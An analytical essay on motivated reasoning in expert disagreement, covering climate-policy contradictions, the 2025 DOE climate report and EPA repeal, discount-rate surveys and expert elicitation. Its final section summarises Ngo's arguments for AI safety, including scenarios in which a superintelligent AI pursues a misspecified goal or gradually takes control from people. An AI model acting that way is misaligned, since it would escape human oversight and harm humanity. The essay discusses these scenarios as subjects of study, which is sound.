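Cigarette companies argued both that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that nobody had proved it. Opponents of cutting greenhouse gas emissions have used a wider range of arguments. Some say the earth is not warming, some that it is warming for natural reasons, and others that warming will do more good than harm. The first two claims cannot both be true, although the second and third can.

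Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd argue in *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science* (2016) that such contradictions are a sign that people opposed the policy before they objected to the science. In their account, people who see regulation or higher taxes as a threat to their worldview or livelihood reject each inconvenient finding as it comes up, without checking whether their objections are consistent. The only thing these objections have in common is that they count against cutting emissions. In climate science, by contrast, findings on subjects from the chemistry of carbon dioxide to sea levels support one another.

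### Pairs of claims that clash

Critics have said that the global temperature record is too unreliable to show warming, and also that warming stopped in 1998, which nobody could know without a reliable record. Critics also favour low estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, while pointing out that the climate changed dramatically long before industrialisation. Slight variations in sunlight drove many of those past changes, and they could not have had such large effects if the climate responded only weakly to outside influences.

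Some contradictions come from a single author. In the book *Heaven and Earth*, the Australian geologist Ian Plimer wrote that "Temperature and CO2 are not connected" and, 133 pages later, that "CO2 keeps our planet warm." The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the surrounding text limits one of them to a particular period.

Other examples are weaker. Christopher Monckton, a British campaigner, wrote in 2010 that temperatures had barely changed since 2001, and in 2011 that city heat and tampering had made a major temperature dataset unreliable. But he argued that the dataset exaggerated warming, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concede in a footnote that somebody who believes this can also believe, without contradiction, that warming has stopped.

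They took their examples from a list of more than a hundred contradictory pairs on Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded to rebut climate myths. They discuss seven in detail and call them representative, then add a table of nine pairs from four people. They don't explain how they searched the four people's writings, and they didn't search the writings of supporters of emission cuts. Anyone who publishes for decades will occasionally contradict themselves, so the examples show that contradictions exist, but not that they are more common among opponents of climate policy.

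### One person or many

Most of the pairs of contradictory arguments come from different people, and dissenters need not share a theory. If one critic doubts the thermometer readings and another thinks the sun is responsible for the warming, they disagree with each other, but neither is inconsistent. Their shared opposition to emission cuts is also unsurprising, because the researchers used it to identify the group.

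Supporters of emissions cuts also disagree about facts. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, and within that range a scientist who expects 2°C and one who expects 4°C cannot both be right. Both can still recommend cuts, as can climate economists who disagree about the damage. The scientists' recommendation is robust if cuts are worthwhile at either figure.

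Lewandowsky and colleagues reply that scientists try to settle their disagreements. When warming seemed to slow in the early 2000s, climate scientists argued in journals about whether there had been a real pause. Critics of climate science, they say, do not argue with one another in this way. Looking at whether allies argue with one another is a better test than counting contradictions, since people who care about the facts should mind when an ally gets them wrong. However, the claim about critics may not be entirely true. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, emails made public by a court case show that the climate sceptic Roy Spencer was disdainful of the arguments of another sceptic, the physicist Will Happer. But if allies disagree only in private, the public is still left with both arguments.

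Lewandowsky and colleagues also observe that few people who predict global cooling will bet on it, and infer that those who refuse know they would lose. The evidence is a handful of declined offers, and people refuse bets for many reasons. If the inference is right, it suggests insincerity more than motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner believes the conclusion and might well take the bet.

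Even one person can raise several incompatible objections honestly. The case for emission cuts has a number of steps: the earth is warming, people are causing it, the effects will be harmful overall, and cuts would prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Suppose a critic gives each step an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

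This critic can think that the case probably fails without thinking that any particular step does, and so can question the temperature measurements one day and the economics the next. The defence doesn't cover somebody who flatly asserts that there is no warming and then that the warming is natural. It also requires honest probabilities, and 80% is far too low for the first two steps, given the evidence. Raising those two to 99% each raises the probability that the whole case holds from 41% to 63%. Even at 41%, emissions cuts might be worth paying for, just as insurance is worth buying for a house that probably won't burn down.

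To show that the same people hold incompatible claims, researchers would have to choose the people before looking for contradictions, collect everything they said over some period, and have somebody who doesn't know their politics judge which statements conflict. They would need to do the same for supporters of cuts. It would be more revealing to find critics who changed their argument but not their policy. If a critic said for years that there was no reason to cut emissions *because* the earth was not warming, then accepted the warming and opposed cuts because it was natural, their opposition probably never depended on the first claim. Researchers could also ask critics what they would recommend if their main factual claim turned out to be false.

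### Dead and alive

Lewandowsky and colleagues call contradiction a known feature of conspiracy thinking, based on a well-known psychology study. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 British students about the death of Princess Diana. The more the students believed that she had faked her own death, the more they tended to believe that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her (r = 0.25).

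Another 102 students answered questions about Osama bin Laden soon after American forces killed him in 2011. Those who believed more strongly that he was still alive also tended to believe more strongly that he had already been dead before the raid (r = 0.21). This relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each student suspected a cover-up. They concluded that distrust of officials makes any alternative to the official story more credible.

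But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Suppose 100 people rate two contradictory theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty answer 1 to both. Ten favour the first theory and answer 4 and 2, and ten favour the second and answer 2 and 4. The correlation across all 100 people is about 0.52, although nobody agrees with both theories. Among the twenty who doubt the official story, the correlation is −1. The Diana results could easily have arisen this way, since the students' average rating of the faked-death theory was only 1.52 out of 7.

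*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The researchers presented 28 pairs of contradictory theories and also asked whether people believed the official account. Overall, the correlation between belief in one theory and belief in the other was 0.40, larger than in the original study. It was 0.43 among people who believed the official account, but −0.13 among those who rejected it. For pairs in which one theory said someone was dead and the other said they were alive, it was −0.25. A few participants believed both theories, but people who believed one were generally no more likely to believe the other. Hagen (2018) had already criticised the original study on philosophical grounds in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*.

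All four of their surveys included a pair of claims from the climate debate: that climate change does not exist, and that it exists but humans are not causing it. The table gives the results for people who rejected the official account.

| Survey | People who rejected the official account | Average agreement that it exists but is natural (1 to 5) | Average agreement that it does not exist (1 to 5) | Correlation |
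|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 61 | 4.03 | 2.57 | Not significant |
| Netherlands | about 404 | 4.26 | 2.94 | 0.33 |
| United States, first | 89 | 4.15 | 2.85 | Negative |
| United States, second | 126 | 3.82 | 2.57 | Negative |

The Dutch figure supports Lewandowsky and colleagues, but the American figures count against them. In every survey, people who rejected the official account mostly agreed that climate change was natural and, on average, slightly disagreed with the claim that it did not exist. Most of them seem to hold one consistent view. But the surveys covered members of the public, so they can't show whether authors and advisers are as consistent, and they don't help reconcile Plimer's two sentences.

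### How the arguments changed

In 2021, Travis Coan and colleagues published a taxonomy of the claims that opponents of climate policy make. Flack, Cook and colleagues describe its five main categories in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*: global warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, its effects are not bad, solutions won't work, and the climate movement is unreliable. Coan's team sorted 7,134 paragraphs from conservative think tanks and sceptical blogs by hand and used them to train a program that could sort the rest.

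They examined about two decades of material and found that these organisations had concentrated on attacking climate science and scientists, and had increasingly challenged climate policy and renewable energy. The organisations kept opposing emission cuts while their arguments shifted from the climate towards the cost and effectiveness of the cuts.

This resembles Lewis's sign of bias, an unchanged recommendation after a change of belief, but there are other explanations. A think tank that stops denying warming as the evidence accumulates is responding to evidence, and "solutions won't work" is compatible with every earlier argument. A think tank's writers may also have changed, for example if an economist replaced a meteorologist. The researchers also chose organisations already known for opposing climate policy, so the sample was unlikely to include many that had come to support it.

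Flack and colleagues found at least one fallacy in the reasoning behind every claim they analysed, but they define a fallacy broadly. They acknowledge that a single policy's effect on the climate might really be negligible, but count the argument as misleading because no single policy could be expected to solve the problem. Someone deciding whether to adopt that policy would still want to know how much it would achieve. Coan's team had cautioned that not every claim in the taxonomy was misinformation. For example, people can legitimately debate whether carbon capture works well enough.

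### Five authors chosen by a minister

In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked five people to review climate science: John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville who maintain a satellite record of temperatures; Judith Curry, a retired climatologist from the Georgia Institute of Technology; Steven Koonin, a physicist who worked at the Energy Department under President Obama; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. They concluded in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that "excessively aggressive" efforts to limit it could do more harm than good.

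Their premises are mostly compatible. *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts* (Spencer, 2025) lists them: warming has been weaker than expected, nobody knows how much of it humans have caused, it has so far done more good than harm to farming and people, severe weather shows no long-term change that can be tied to emissions, and climate models are unfit for guiding policy. These could all be true at once, and all are consistent with the fact that the earth is warming.

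Wright wrote that the authors might not always agree, but their summary gives one position for all five. Some differences appear in their other work. In 2014, Curry and Nicholas Lewis estimated climate sensitivity at roughly 1.5°C, while a draft of the joint report put the estimates based on observations at 1.8 to 2.7°C, though eleven years of new data could explain the gap.

Christy is also one of the four individuals in Lewandowsky and colleagues' table. Models predict that the air high above the tropics should warm faster than the surface. In 2013, Christy wrote that any source of heat should have this effect. In 2014, he and Richard McNider wrote that it was supposed to be a real signal of warming from carbon dioxide. Both can be true, since carbon dioxide is one source of heat. But if any source of heat should have this effect, its absence is evidence of a fault in the models or the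 measurements, not evidence that something other than carbon dioxide is warming the planet.

The way the authors were chosen explains their agreement better than contradiction does. Wright said he chose them for their "rigor, honesty, and willingness to elevate the debate", and that he had no control over their conclusions. A critic at Skeptical Science replied that anyone could have guessed ten years earlier several of the people who would write such a report. If so, agreement among the five is little more evidence than the opinion of one, as with the cigarette companies' historians, even if all five are sincere.

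The published preface describes their task as covering issues relevant to energy policy, including evidence that challenges the consensus. A draft dated eight days earlier, which Koonin sent to his co-authors (*Responses to DOE reviewers*, 2025), instead describes a "particular focus" on whether carbon dioxide emissions "endanger the U.S. public". That is close to the legal question the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered in 2009, when its endangerment finding held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. The EPA proposed to repeal it on 29 July 2025, the day the Energy Department released the report.

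The emails contain some signs of reasoning towards a conclusion. In one exchange, members of the group went through official statements about climate harm to see which they could refute, and found some of the wording "too soft" for a firm refutation (the Environmental Defense Fund obtained the exchange through a lawsuit). Kunda says motivated reasoners search in this way. But anyone asked to challenge a consensus would do the same, and a government can reasonably commission such a challenge, provided it doesn't treat the result as a balanced assessment.

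### What reviewers and a judge said

NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) reports that the economist Richard Tol told Curry the report was "Not your best work." Spencer wrote to the others that he had thought Tol was on "our side". Tol later joined 85 scientists in a critical review. His criticism carries more weight than most because at least Spencer had expected his support.

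Other critics disputed particular premises. The authors had said that oversensitive models and implausible emission scenarios produce exaggerated forecasts. In Carbon Brief's *DOE factcheck*, the climate modeller Veronika Eyring answered that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, already allows for models that predict too much or too little warming. If Eyring is right, the authors had found a real fault in some models, but it doesn't affect the official projections. A separate review by the US National Academies found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

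The authors' main defence, given in their preface, is that they had less than two months, so they chose topics that recent assessments had played down or left out and did not try to cover everything. That fairly answers the charge of omitting evidence, but it means that readers can't take the report as a summary of the overall evidence. In her blog post *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) quoted one critical statement that a credible assessment needs authors who represent the full range of defensible views in each field.

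They also made changes after Energy Department scientists reviewed the draft. The draft summary had said that most extreme weather showed no long-term trend, and the published one limits this claim to the United States. They cut from the summary a claim that the change in ocean acidity was within the range of natural variability. They did not change a word of the sentence warning against aggressive policies. The corrections were modest, and an honest author might not have thought they affected the policy.

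In January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the group was an official advisory committee, which by law should have met in public and included a balance of viewpoints. Friedman reported in the New York Times that the Energy Department did not deny violating both requirements. Young did not rule on whether the group's claims were true. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law.

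### The same repeal for different reasons

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 without relying on the report. Its proposal had argued that the evidence of danger was not reliable enough. That argument relied heavily on a draft by the five authors, according to *Regulatory Reset*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In the final rule, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, regardless of the scientific evidence. The agency dropped the report because of concerns that commenters had raised, according to a footnote described in E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

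So the agency gave up a premise and kept its recommendation. However, it had offered the scientific argument only as an alternative to the legal one, which is an accepted practice in law. If the agency is right about the law, the repeal never needed the report. Still, the change suggests that the agency's position did not depend on the state of the science, and that the five authors' agreement should not have made anyone more confident that the repeal was correct.

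A second argument, that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile because it would barely affect the climate, is more suspicious. The agency made it in both the proposal and the final rule. In July 2026, states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal complained that the proposal had based this argument on the five authors' draft, while the final rule based it on a new analysis whose data and methods the agency had not previously disclosed. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls the complaint trivial in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

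If vehicle limits make almost no difference to the climate under any reasonable assumptions, two different analyses should agree, and their agreement would be trivial. The challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo this part of its analysis. According to *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026), no court had reached a final decision on the repeal by early December 2026.

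## Asking experts for facts and recommendations separately

Five authors assessed the science for the US energy secretary and warned against aggressive climate policies in the same report, so a reader who doubted the warning could not easily tell which scientific judgement it depended on. Officials in Denver had a similar problem in the 1970s, when rival experts told them which bullet the police should carry. Two researchers avoided this problem by no longer asking the experts for a recommendation.

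The police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which expand on impact, because they thought the old bullets too often failed to stop an attacker. Civil liberties and community groups objected that hollow points would cause worse wounds. Both sides had ballistics experts, who argued for or against a bullet as a whole. An expert who told the city to buy hollow points was making a claim about ballistics, but also judging how much extra injury was acceptable in return for stopping an attacker sooner, and ballistics experts have no special authority on that.

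In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, Hammond and Adelman (1976) describe how they separated facts from recommendations in a dispute over which bullet the police should use. They picked out three effects that mattered: how well a bullet stops the person it hits, how badly it injures them, and how much it endangers bystanders. City officials and other interested people rated imaginary bullets with different mixtures of these effects, and the researchers used the ratings to work out how much weight each person gave each effect. Experts rated real bullets on each effect, without recommending one. The researchers then multiplied each expert rating by the weight of that effect and added up the results, using equal weights in the final calculation.

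Both sides had assumed that a bullet with more stopping power must cause worse injuries. The experts' ratings showed that this was not always true. One bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause severe injuries. Both the city council and the police accepted it.

Some invented scores show why the separation helps. Each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Avoiding severe injury | Safety of bystanders | Average |
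|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Police's choice | 80 | 20 | 60 | 53 |
| Third bullet | 65 | 55 | 65 | 62 |

The third bullet scores better than the old one on every effect, so officials should prefer it however they weight the effects. If the other effects share the remaining weight equally, it also beats the police's choice unless stopping power gets more than about 57% of the weight. An official who still wants the police's choice has to defend giving stopping power that much weight or dispute a particular score.

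Hammond and Adelman's success was a single case, and everyone's acceptance of the bullet doesn't show that the ratings were right. The separation was also imperfect, because deciding what counts as a severe injury involves values, and somebody had to choose the three effects. But it prevented an expert from presenting a preference as a technical judgement. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) later argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that science is often used poorly in policy because people overlook the available methods for dealing with uncertain scientific judgements. They considered such methods as necessary as further research.

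### A rate made from three numbers

Economists who advise on long-lived projects combine facts and values in a single number, the social discount rate. This is the yearly rate at which a government marks down future benefits to compare them with present costs. At 2%, a benefit of £1 million a century from now is worth about £138,000 today. At 1.4%, the central rate in Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics, it is worth about £249,000. At 4.5%, a long-term rate used by the economist William Nordhaus, it is worth about £12,000. Stern and Nordhaus therefore reached very different conclusions about how much to spend on preventing climate change.

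The best-known way to calculate the rate is the Ramsey formula:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a benefit counts each year simply because it comes later. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. An economist who chooses 0.5% for δ and 1 for η, and who expects growth of 1.6%, gets

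0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%

The growth forecast is a factual premise. The other two numbers are largely value judgements, although some economists try to infer them from how people save and invest.

Two economists can therefore recommend the same rate even though their forecasts are incompatible. Suppose the first expects growth of 1% and chooses 0 for δ and 2 for η, while the second expects growth of 2% and chooses 1% for δ and 0.5 for η. Both recommend 2%. If they swapped forecasts, the first would recommend 4% and the second 1.5%. Like the duellists, they would fail the stricter version of the no-betting test.

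### Do economists' own premises lead to their rates?

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked experts separately for the components of the discount rate and for the rate they recommended. They identified 627 potential experts, nearly all economists, who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. In 2014 they received 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers. The questions were about a global public project with effects over more than a century.

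| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Loss of value of extra money (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

Respondents also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of them, this range included 2%. That is better evidence of agreement than the 92% whose range overlapped the interval from 1% to 3%. An economist who would accept 0% to 1% and another who would accept 3% to 5% both count towards the 92%, though no rate would suit them both. The interval is also wide in practice, since the £1 million benefit in a century is worth £370,000 at 1% and £52,000 at 3%.

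Drupp and colleagues then put each person's components into the Ramsey formula. The result matched the rate that person had recommended in only 36 cases, or roughly one in five, since at most 173 people gave all the numbers the formula needs. Some of these matches may be accidental. On average, the formula gave 3.5%, about 1.2 percentage points more than people recommended.

This mismatch is not visible in the survey's medians. The worked example above used the median answer for each component and gave 2.1%, which is very close to the median recommendation. A reader who saw only the medians might conclude that economists were applying the formula, when most were not.

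That doesn't make them inconsistent. The survey never mentioned the formula, and it leaves out several things that an economist might reasonably include. One is uncertainty about growth, since a cautious society saves more if the future might turn out badly. In a common extension of the formula, this lowers the rate by

½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²

where σ measures how much growth varies. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6%, a figure from the economist Christian Gollier's work, the reduction is just 0.13 percentage points. For the 97 people who recommended less than the formula implied, this kind of uncertainty could explain the whole gap only if σ averaged 11%, well above standard estimates.

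Respondents offered other reasons in their comments. Some feared rare disasters worse than ordinary ups and downs. Some thought that the rate should fall over time, or that nature would become more valuable as it became scarcer. Those who mentioned scarcity recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the others did, which is consistent with their argument. Others recommended rates above the formula's, often because a government could earn a higher return by investing elsewhere.

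When a recommendation doesn't follow from an expert's stated premises, the next step is to ask the expert what is missing and test the answer on another case. For example, an economist who wants a low discount rate for a wetland because wetlands are getting scarcer should accept a higher one for a motorway. If the economist wants the low rate for both, scarcity was probably not the reason.

### Eleven philosophers

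Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, sent the same questions to 46 philosophers with expertise in discounting. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave numbers and 11 recommended a rate. Their average recommendation was 2.27%, the same as the economists'.

Philosophers tended to give less weight to pure time preference, since many think it unfair to discount people's welfare just because they live later. Ten of them gave both δ and η, with medians of 0.075% and 1.25. If growth is 1.6%, the formula gives a rate of about 2.1%, the same as with the economists' medians. The philosophers' lower impatience was offset by their greater aversion to inequality, which justifies spending less on future people if they will be richer.

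Nesje and colleagues put both sets of medians into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The philosophers' medians implied that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 did $219 of damage, and the economists' medians implied $227. In both cases the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

The two disciplines' growth forecasts did not differ significantly, so the different reasons in the study's title are mainly ethical, and neither discipline has to be wrong about the facts. Their agreement is therefore less puzzling than the agreement between economists with opposite population forecasts.

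But the agreement is between two sets of medians. None of the philosophers held the median pair of values, and when the researchers ran the model with each philosopher's own values, only six of the ten runs kept warming below 2°C by the end of the century. Taking the median of these individual results, rather than running the model with the median values, cuts the damage per ton to $112, compared with an equivalent figure of $130 for economists. How the researchers summarised the answers therefore mattered much more than which discipline gave them.

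Some philosophers declined to give a discount rate because they rejected the approach, so the comparison left out the people most likely to disagree. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of philosophers (ten out of eleven) were comfortable with 2%. In the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*, Ben Groom, one of the researchers, said that the agreement "builds academic expert consensus" and would help new US government guidance. One philosopher in the survey had written that philosophers did not understand social discounting well, so any agreement would be "poorly informed" and would lend the economists undue support.

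### Why so many chose two per cent

The 2% recommendation is plainly not robust under the Ramsey formula, which gave individual economists rates anywhere from −2% to 26%. A decision about a particular project can still be robust. If flood defences are worth building at both 1% and 3%, economists who recommend rates in that range can agree to build them. But if the defences are worth building only at rates below 1.8%, agreement on "about 2%" does little to settle the decision.

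Another possibility is anchoring, in which people start from a familiar number and don't move far enough away from it. Two per cent was the most common answer in the survey for growth, the interest rate and the discount rate. It was also the most common discount rate in a survey of more than 2,000 economists that Martin Weitzman published in 2001, although the average in that survey was about 4%. One respondent to the later survey called a 2% growth forecast "some kind of unimaginative number" that sounded plausible.

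The recommended rates also varied much less than the rates implied by the formula, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points compared with 3.5. Under the formula, someone whose δ is one point higher should recommend a rate one point higher, but in the survey the difference was only about a third of a point. People who start at 2% and adjust a little would produce this pattern.

Economists could also have arrived at similar recommended rates by looking at the bond market. Those who forecast a risk-free interest rate one percentage point higher recommended a rate half a point higher on average, and the median forecast was 2%. This is a respectable method, because interest rates show what public money could earn elsewhere. The recommended rates may also vary less than the rates calculated from η and g partly because multiplying two rough guesses exaggerates the errors in both. The British, French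 and American governments were using higher long-term rates at the time, so if the economists were anchored, it was not on official figures.

The third explanation is that the economists' motives influenced their recommendations. Most of those who departed from the formula recommended a lower rate than it gave, and a low rate helps to justify spending on the climate. One respondent objected to such surveys because experts "may have hidden incentives and hidden agendas of their own." If a wish for climate action were lowering the rates, the effect should be most visible among environmental economists. They were more likely than other economists to answer the survey, but they did not recommend significantly different rates.

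That is only indirect evidence, because nobody asked the respondents which policies they favoured. Researchers could get better evidence by describing the same costs and benefits to half the economists as protection against rising seas and to the other half as protection against earthquakes. If economists who campaign for climate action gave the sea project a lower discount rate and could not explain why, motive would be a more plausible explanation. Until someone does this, custom and a shared reliance on interest rates explain the agreement better. A government can reasonably use 2% as its default, but it should not assume that the 77% who would accept that rate each arrived at it independently.

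### What a formal elicitation adds

The discounting survey asked for seven quick answers. Expert elicitation is a more structured way to collect experts' judgements, usually as probabilities, and an interview can take hours. The interviewer defines each quantity precisely enough that someone could later determine its value. The expert reviews the evidence, then gives the highest and lowest plausible values before a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer may also ask the expert to imagine that the true value fell outside the range and explain how that could have happened.

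Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many of these exercises, reviewed them in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). One reason to ask for numerical probabilities is that experts can use the same word to mean different things. When Morgan asked members of a committee advising the EPA for the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. Two of them could have signed a statement that a chemical was likely to cause cancer while holding very different beliefs about how probable that was.

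Asking experts for numbers raises a different problem, overconfidence. When experts are 98% sure that a value lies within a range, they should be wrong only 2% of the time. In the studies Morgan collected, they were usually wrong many times as often.

Morgan also warns against averaging the answers of experts who disagree about how the world works. It is better to run the policy analysis separately with each expert's numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. For the railway, averaging one economist's forecast of 33% growth with the other's forecast of a 10% decline gives about 12% growth, which neither economist believes.

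The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to decide how much weight to give each expert. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer questions from the same field whose answers the organisers already know. Suppose an expert gives 20 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. About two should miss. If eight miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose ranges were as reliable as claimed would miss that many or more less than one time in 2,000. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, since a range can be correct but too wide to be useful, such as an estimate that a town's population is between ten and ten million. Experts who score badly may get no weight.

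Researchers have disputed how well these scores predict performance on new questions. The method is also hard to apply to discounting because no one has a set of century-long growth forecasts to score. δ has no correct value, so an elicitation can only record what people think it should be.

### Where a stake still gets in

Cooke's test can miss motivated reasoning even on factual questions. An economist who wants the railway has no reason to distort estimates of last year's ticket sales or the population of a distant city. The same economist could score well on these questions and then give a forecast for the region that strongly favors the railway.

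Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call such distortions motivational biases and separate them from ordinary errors of thinking. For example, people who want a particular option can shift probabilities, values or weights in its favour. They write that motivational biases are difficult to correct and have been studied less than errors of thinking. Their suggestions include using several experts with different points of view and holding people accountable for their judgements.

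Separating facts from recommendations makes this kind of bias harder to act on but doesn't prevent it. In the invented bullet scores, an expert who wanted the police's choice of bullet could favor it without recommending anything, by raising its score for avoiding severe injury from 20 to 50. That would raise the bullet's average from 53 to 63, just enough to beat the third bullet.

As precautions, the organisers can collect the ratings before anyone knows the weights, hide the names of the bullets and compare the ratings with laboratory measurements. They can also have experts challenge one another's numbers, as the organisers of a later project did with AI forecasters, which may expose a score biased towards an expert's preferred policy. None of these precautions helps much if the organisers choose only experts who want the same policy.

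### When only the verdict is public

Most governments don't run elicitations, and outsiders usually see a decision with a few sentences of explanation. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* (Heesen, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) shows how little outsiders can learn from that. In the model, a researcher and a policymaker judge a policy from two bodies of evidence. For a cull of wild horses, one might concern the damage the horses do to the land and the other how much the public values them. Each person weights the two bodies of evidence and recommends the policy if the total support is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

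In one of their simulations, the first body of evidence supports the policy at 0.7 and the second at 0.2. The researcher gives the first 90% of the weight, and the policymaker gives both the same weight:

Researcher: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

Policymaker: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The researcher recommends the cull and the policymaker rejects it, although both have understood the evidence perfectly. Their different weights may be legitimate, since a policymaker has to consider more than ecology. Suppose instead that the policymaker used the researcher's weights but misread the ecological evidence as 0.48. The result would again be about 0.45. Heesen and colleagues prove that, without knowing how the policymaker read and weighted the evidence, nobody can tell these two situations apart.

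They apply the model only to disagreement, but the same arithmetic can produce agreement. If a policymaker gives both bodies of evidence equal weight but overstates the first as 0.9, the total is 0.55, and the policymaker joins the researcher in recommending the cull. Disagreement prompts people to ask questions, but an observer who saw these two agree would have no reason to suspect that one of them had got the evidence wrong.

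Heesen and colleagues call for "transparency of reasoning," meaning that policymakers should disclose all the evidence they considered and how strongly it supports the policy. Their main example is the Western Australian government's decision to use drumlines, baited hooks for catching sharks. The government cited anecdotes about lost tourism and "substantial public concern" about safety. A marine biologist who opposed the drumlines might have concluded that the government simply gave more weight to public opinion. But when researchers obtained the documents through freedom of information requests, they found that the evidence of public opinion did not exist.

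Heesen and colleagues would ideally like policymakers to explain decisions as fully as judges do, but they accept that this would take too long. They suggest that policymakers instead list their evidence and grade its support for the policy as strong, moderate or weak. That would have exposed the gap in the shark case much sooner. It would help less in the horse case, because a single grade combines how someone read the evidence with how much weight they gave it, and in the model an outsider needs to know both.

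Disclosure has another weakness if it comes after the decision. The motivated reasoners Kunda described want a persuasive case, so they may be happy to publish their reasons. The minister could instead ask both economists for their population forecasts before the government names the railway lines it is considering, when neither can be sure which forecast will be convenient. An economist who already works for the construction company may know anyway, so the minister might do better to get the forecasts from demographers who haven't heard about the railway.

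## Many arguments for one conclusion about AI and extinction

The minister could look for demographers who had never heard of the railway. People that detached are harder to find on whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity, since many of those who study the question took it up because they were worried.

People who worry about AI don't all worry for the same reason. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) lists at least six serious arguments for making AI safety a priority, and observes that a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. One is that a superintelligent AI with a badly specified goal would become too powerful to stop almost as soon as it passed human level. Another is that specifying the goal well wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to make an AI adopt it (Ngo calls this the target loading problem).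 A third is that AI would come to dominate the economy, as companies that slowed down to make it safe lost out to companies that didn't. The others are that no human can safely hold the power AI would give, that people would misuse AI, and that anything with such large effects deserves study.

More arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but Ngo pointed out that weak arguments are easy to make up. Ngo wrote that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition". This is Lewis's sign of bias applied to a whole field.

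Ngo also gave a reply, crediting it to another AI researcher, Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared that a government would use them deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have had motives as varied as those of the people at the conference, and they would still have been right to worry.

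The example shows that a movement whose members have different reasons can be right, but not how often this happens, since Barnes picked a fear that proved justified. The four nuclear fears are also compatible with one another, so Barnes's reply doesn't apply to people whose reasons conflict. Ngo's evidence for the warning is limited too, because seeing a variety of reasons at one conference doesn't show that anybody there had dropped an old reason and found a new one.

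### Different arguments and incompatible ones

Target loading and misuse are different arguments, but both can be true, and they cover opposite cases. If engineers can't make an AI adopt the goals they choose, it may pursue something nobody wanted. If they can, a dictator can choose the goals. Someone who accepts both arguments has a reason for caution whether or not engineers solve the technical problem.

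The arguments about a sudden jump and about economic competition are harder to combine. In the first, AI improves too fast for people to notice and correct a mistake. In the second, people lose control more slowly, as AI systems earn most of the money and make decisions too complex for anyone to check. Ngo attributes the first to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom and the second to Paul Christiano, who disagrees that AI will improve so quickly and discontinuously. At least one side is wrong about the speed, yet all three recommend work on AI safety.

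A funder can still get something from both. Suppose the funder gives a sudden jump a probability of 0.3 and a gradual takeover 0.6, and thinks that disaster would follow in 20% of the first cases and 10% of the second. The total risk from the two is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12

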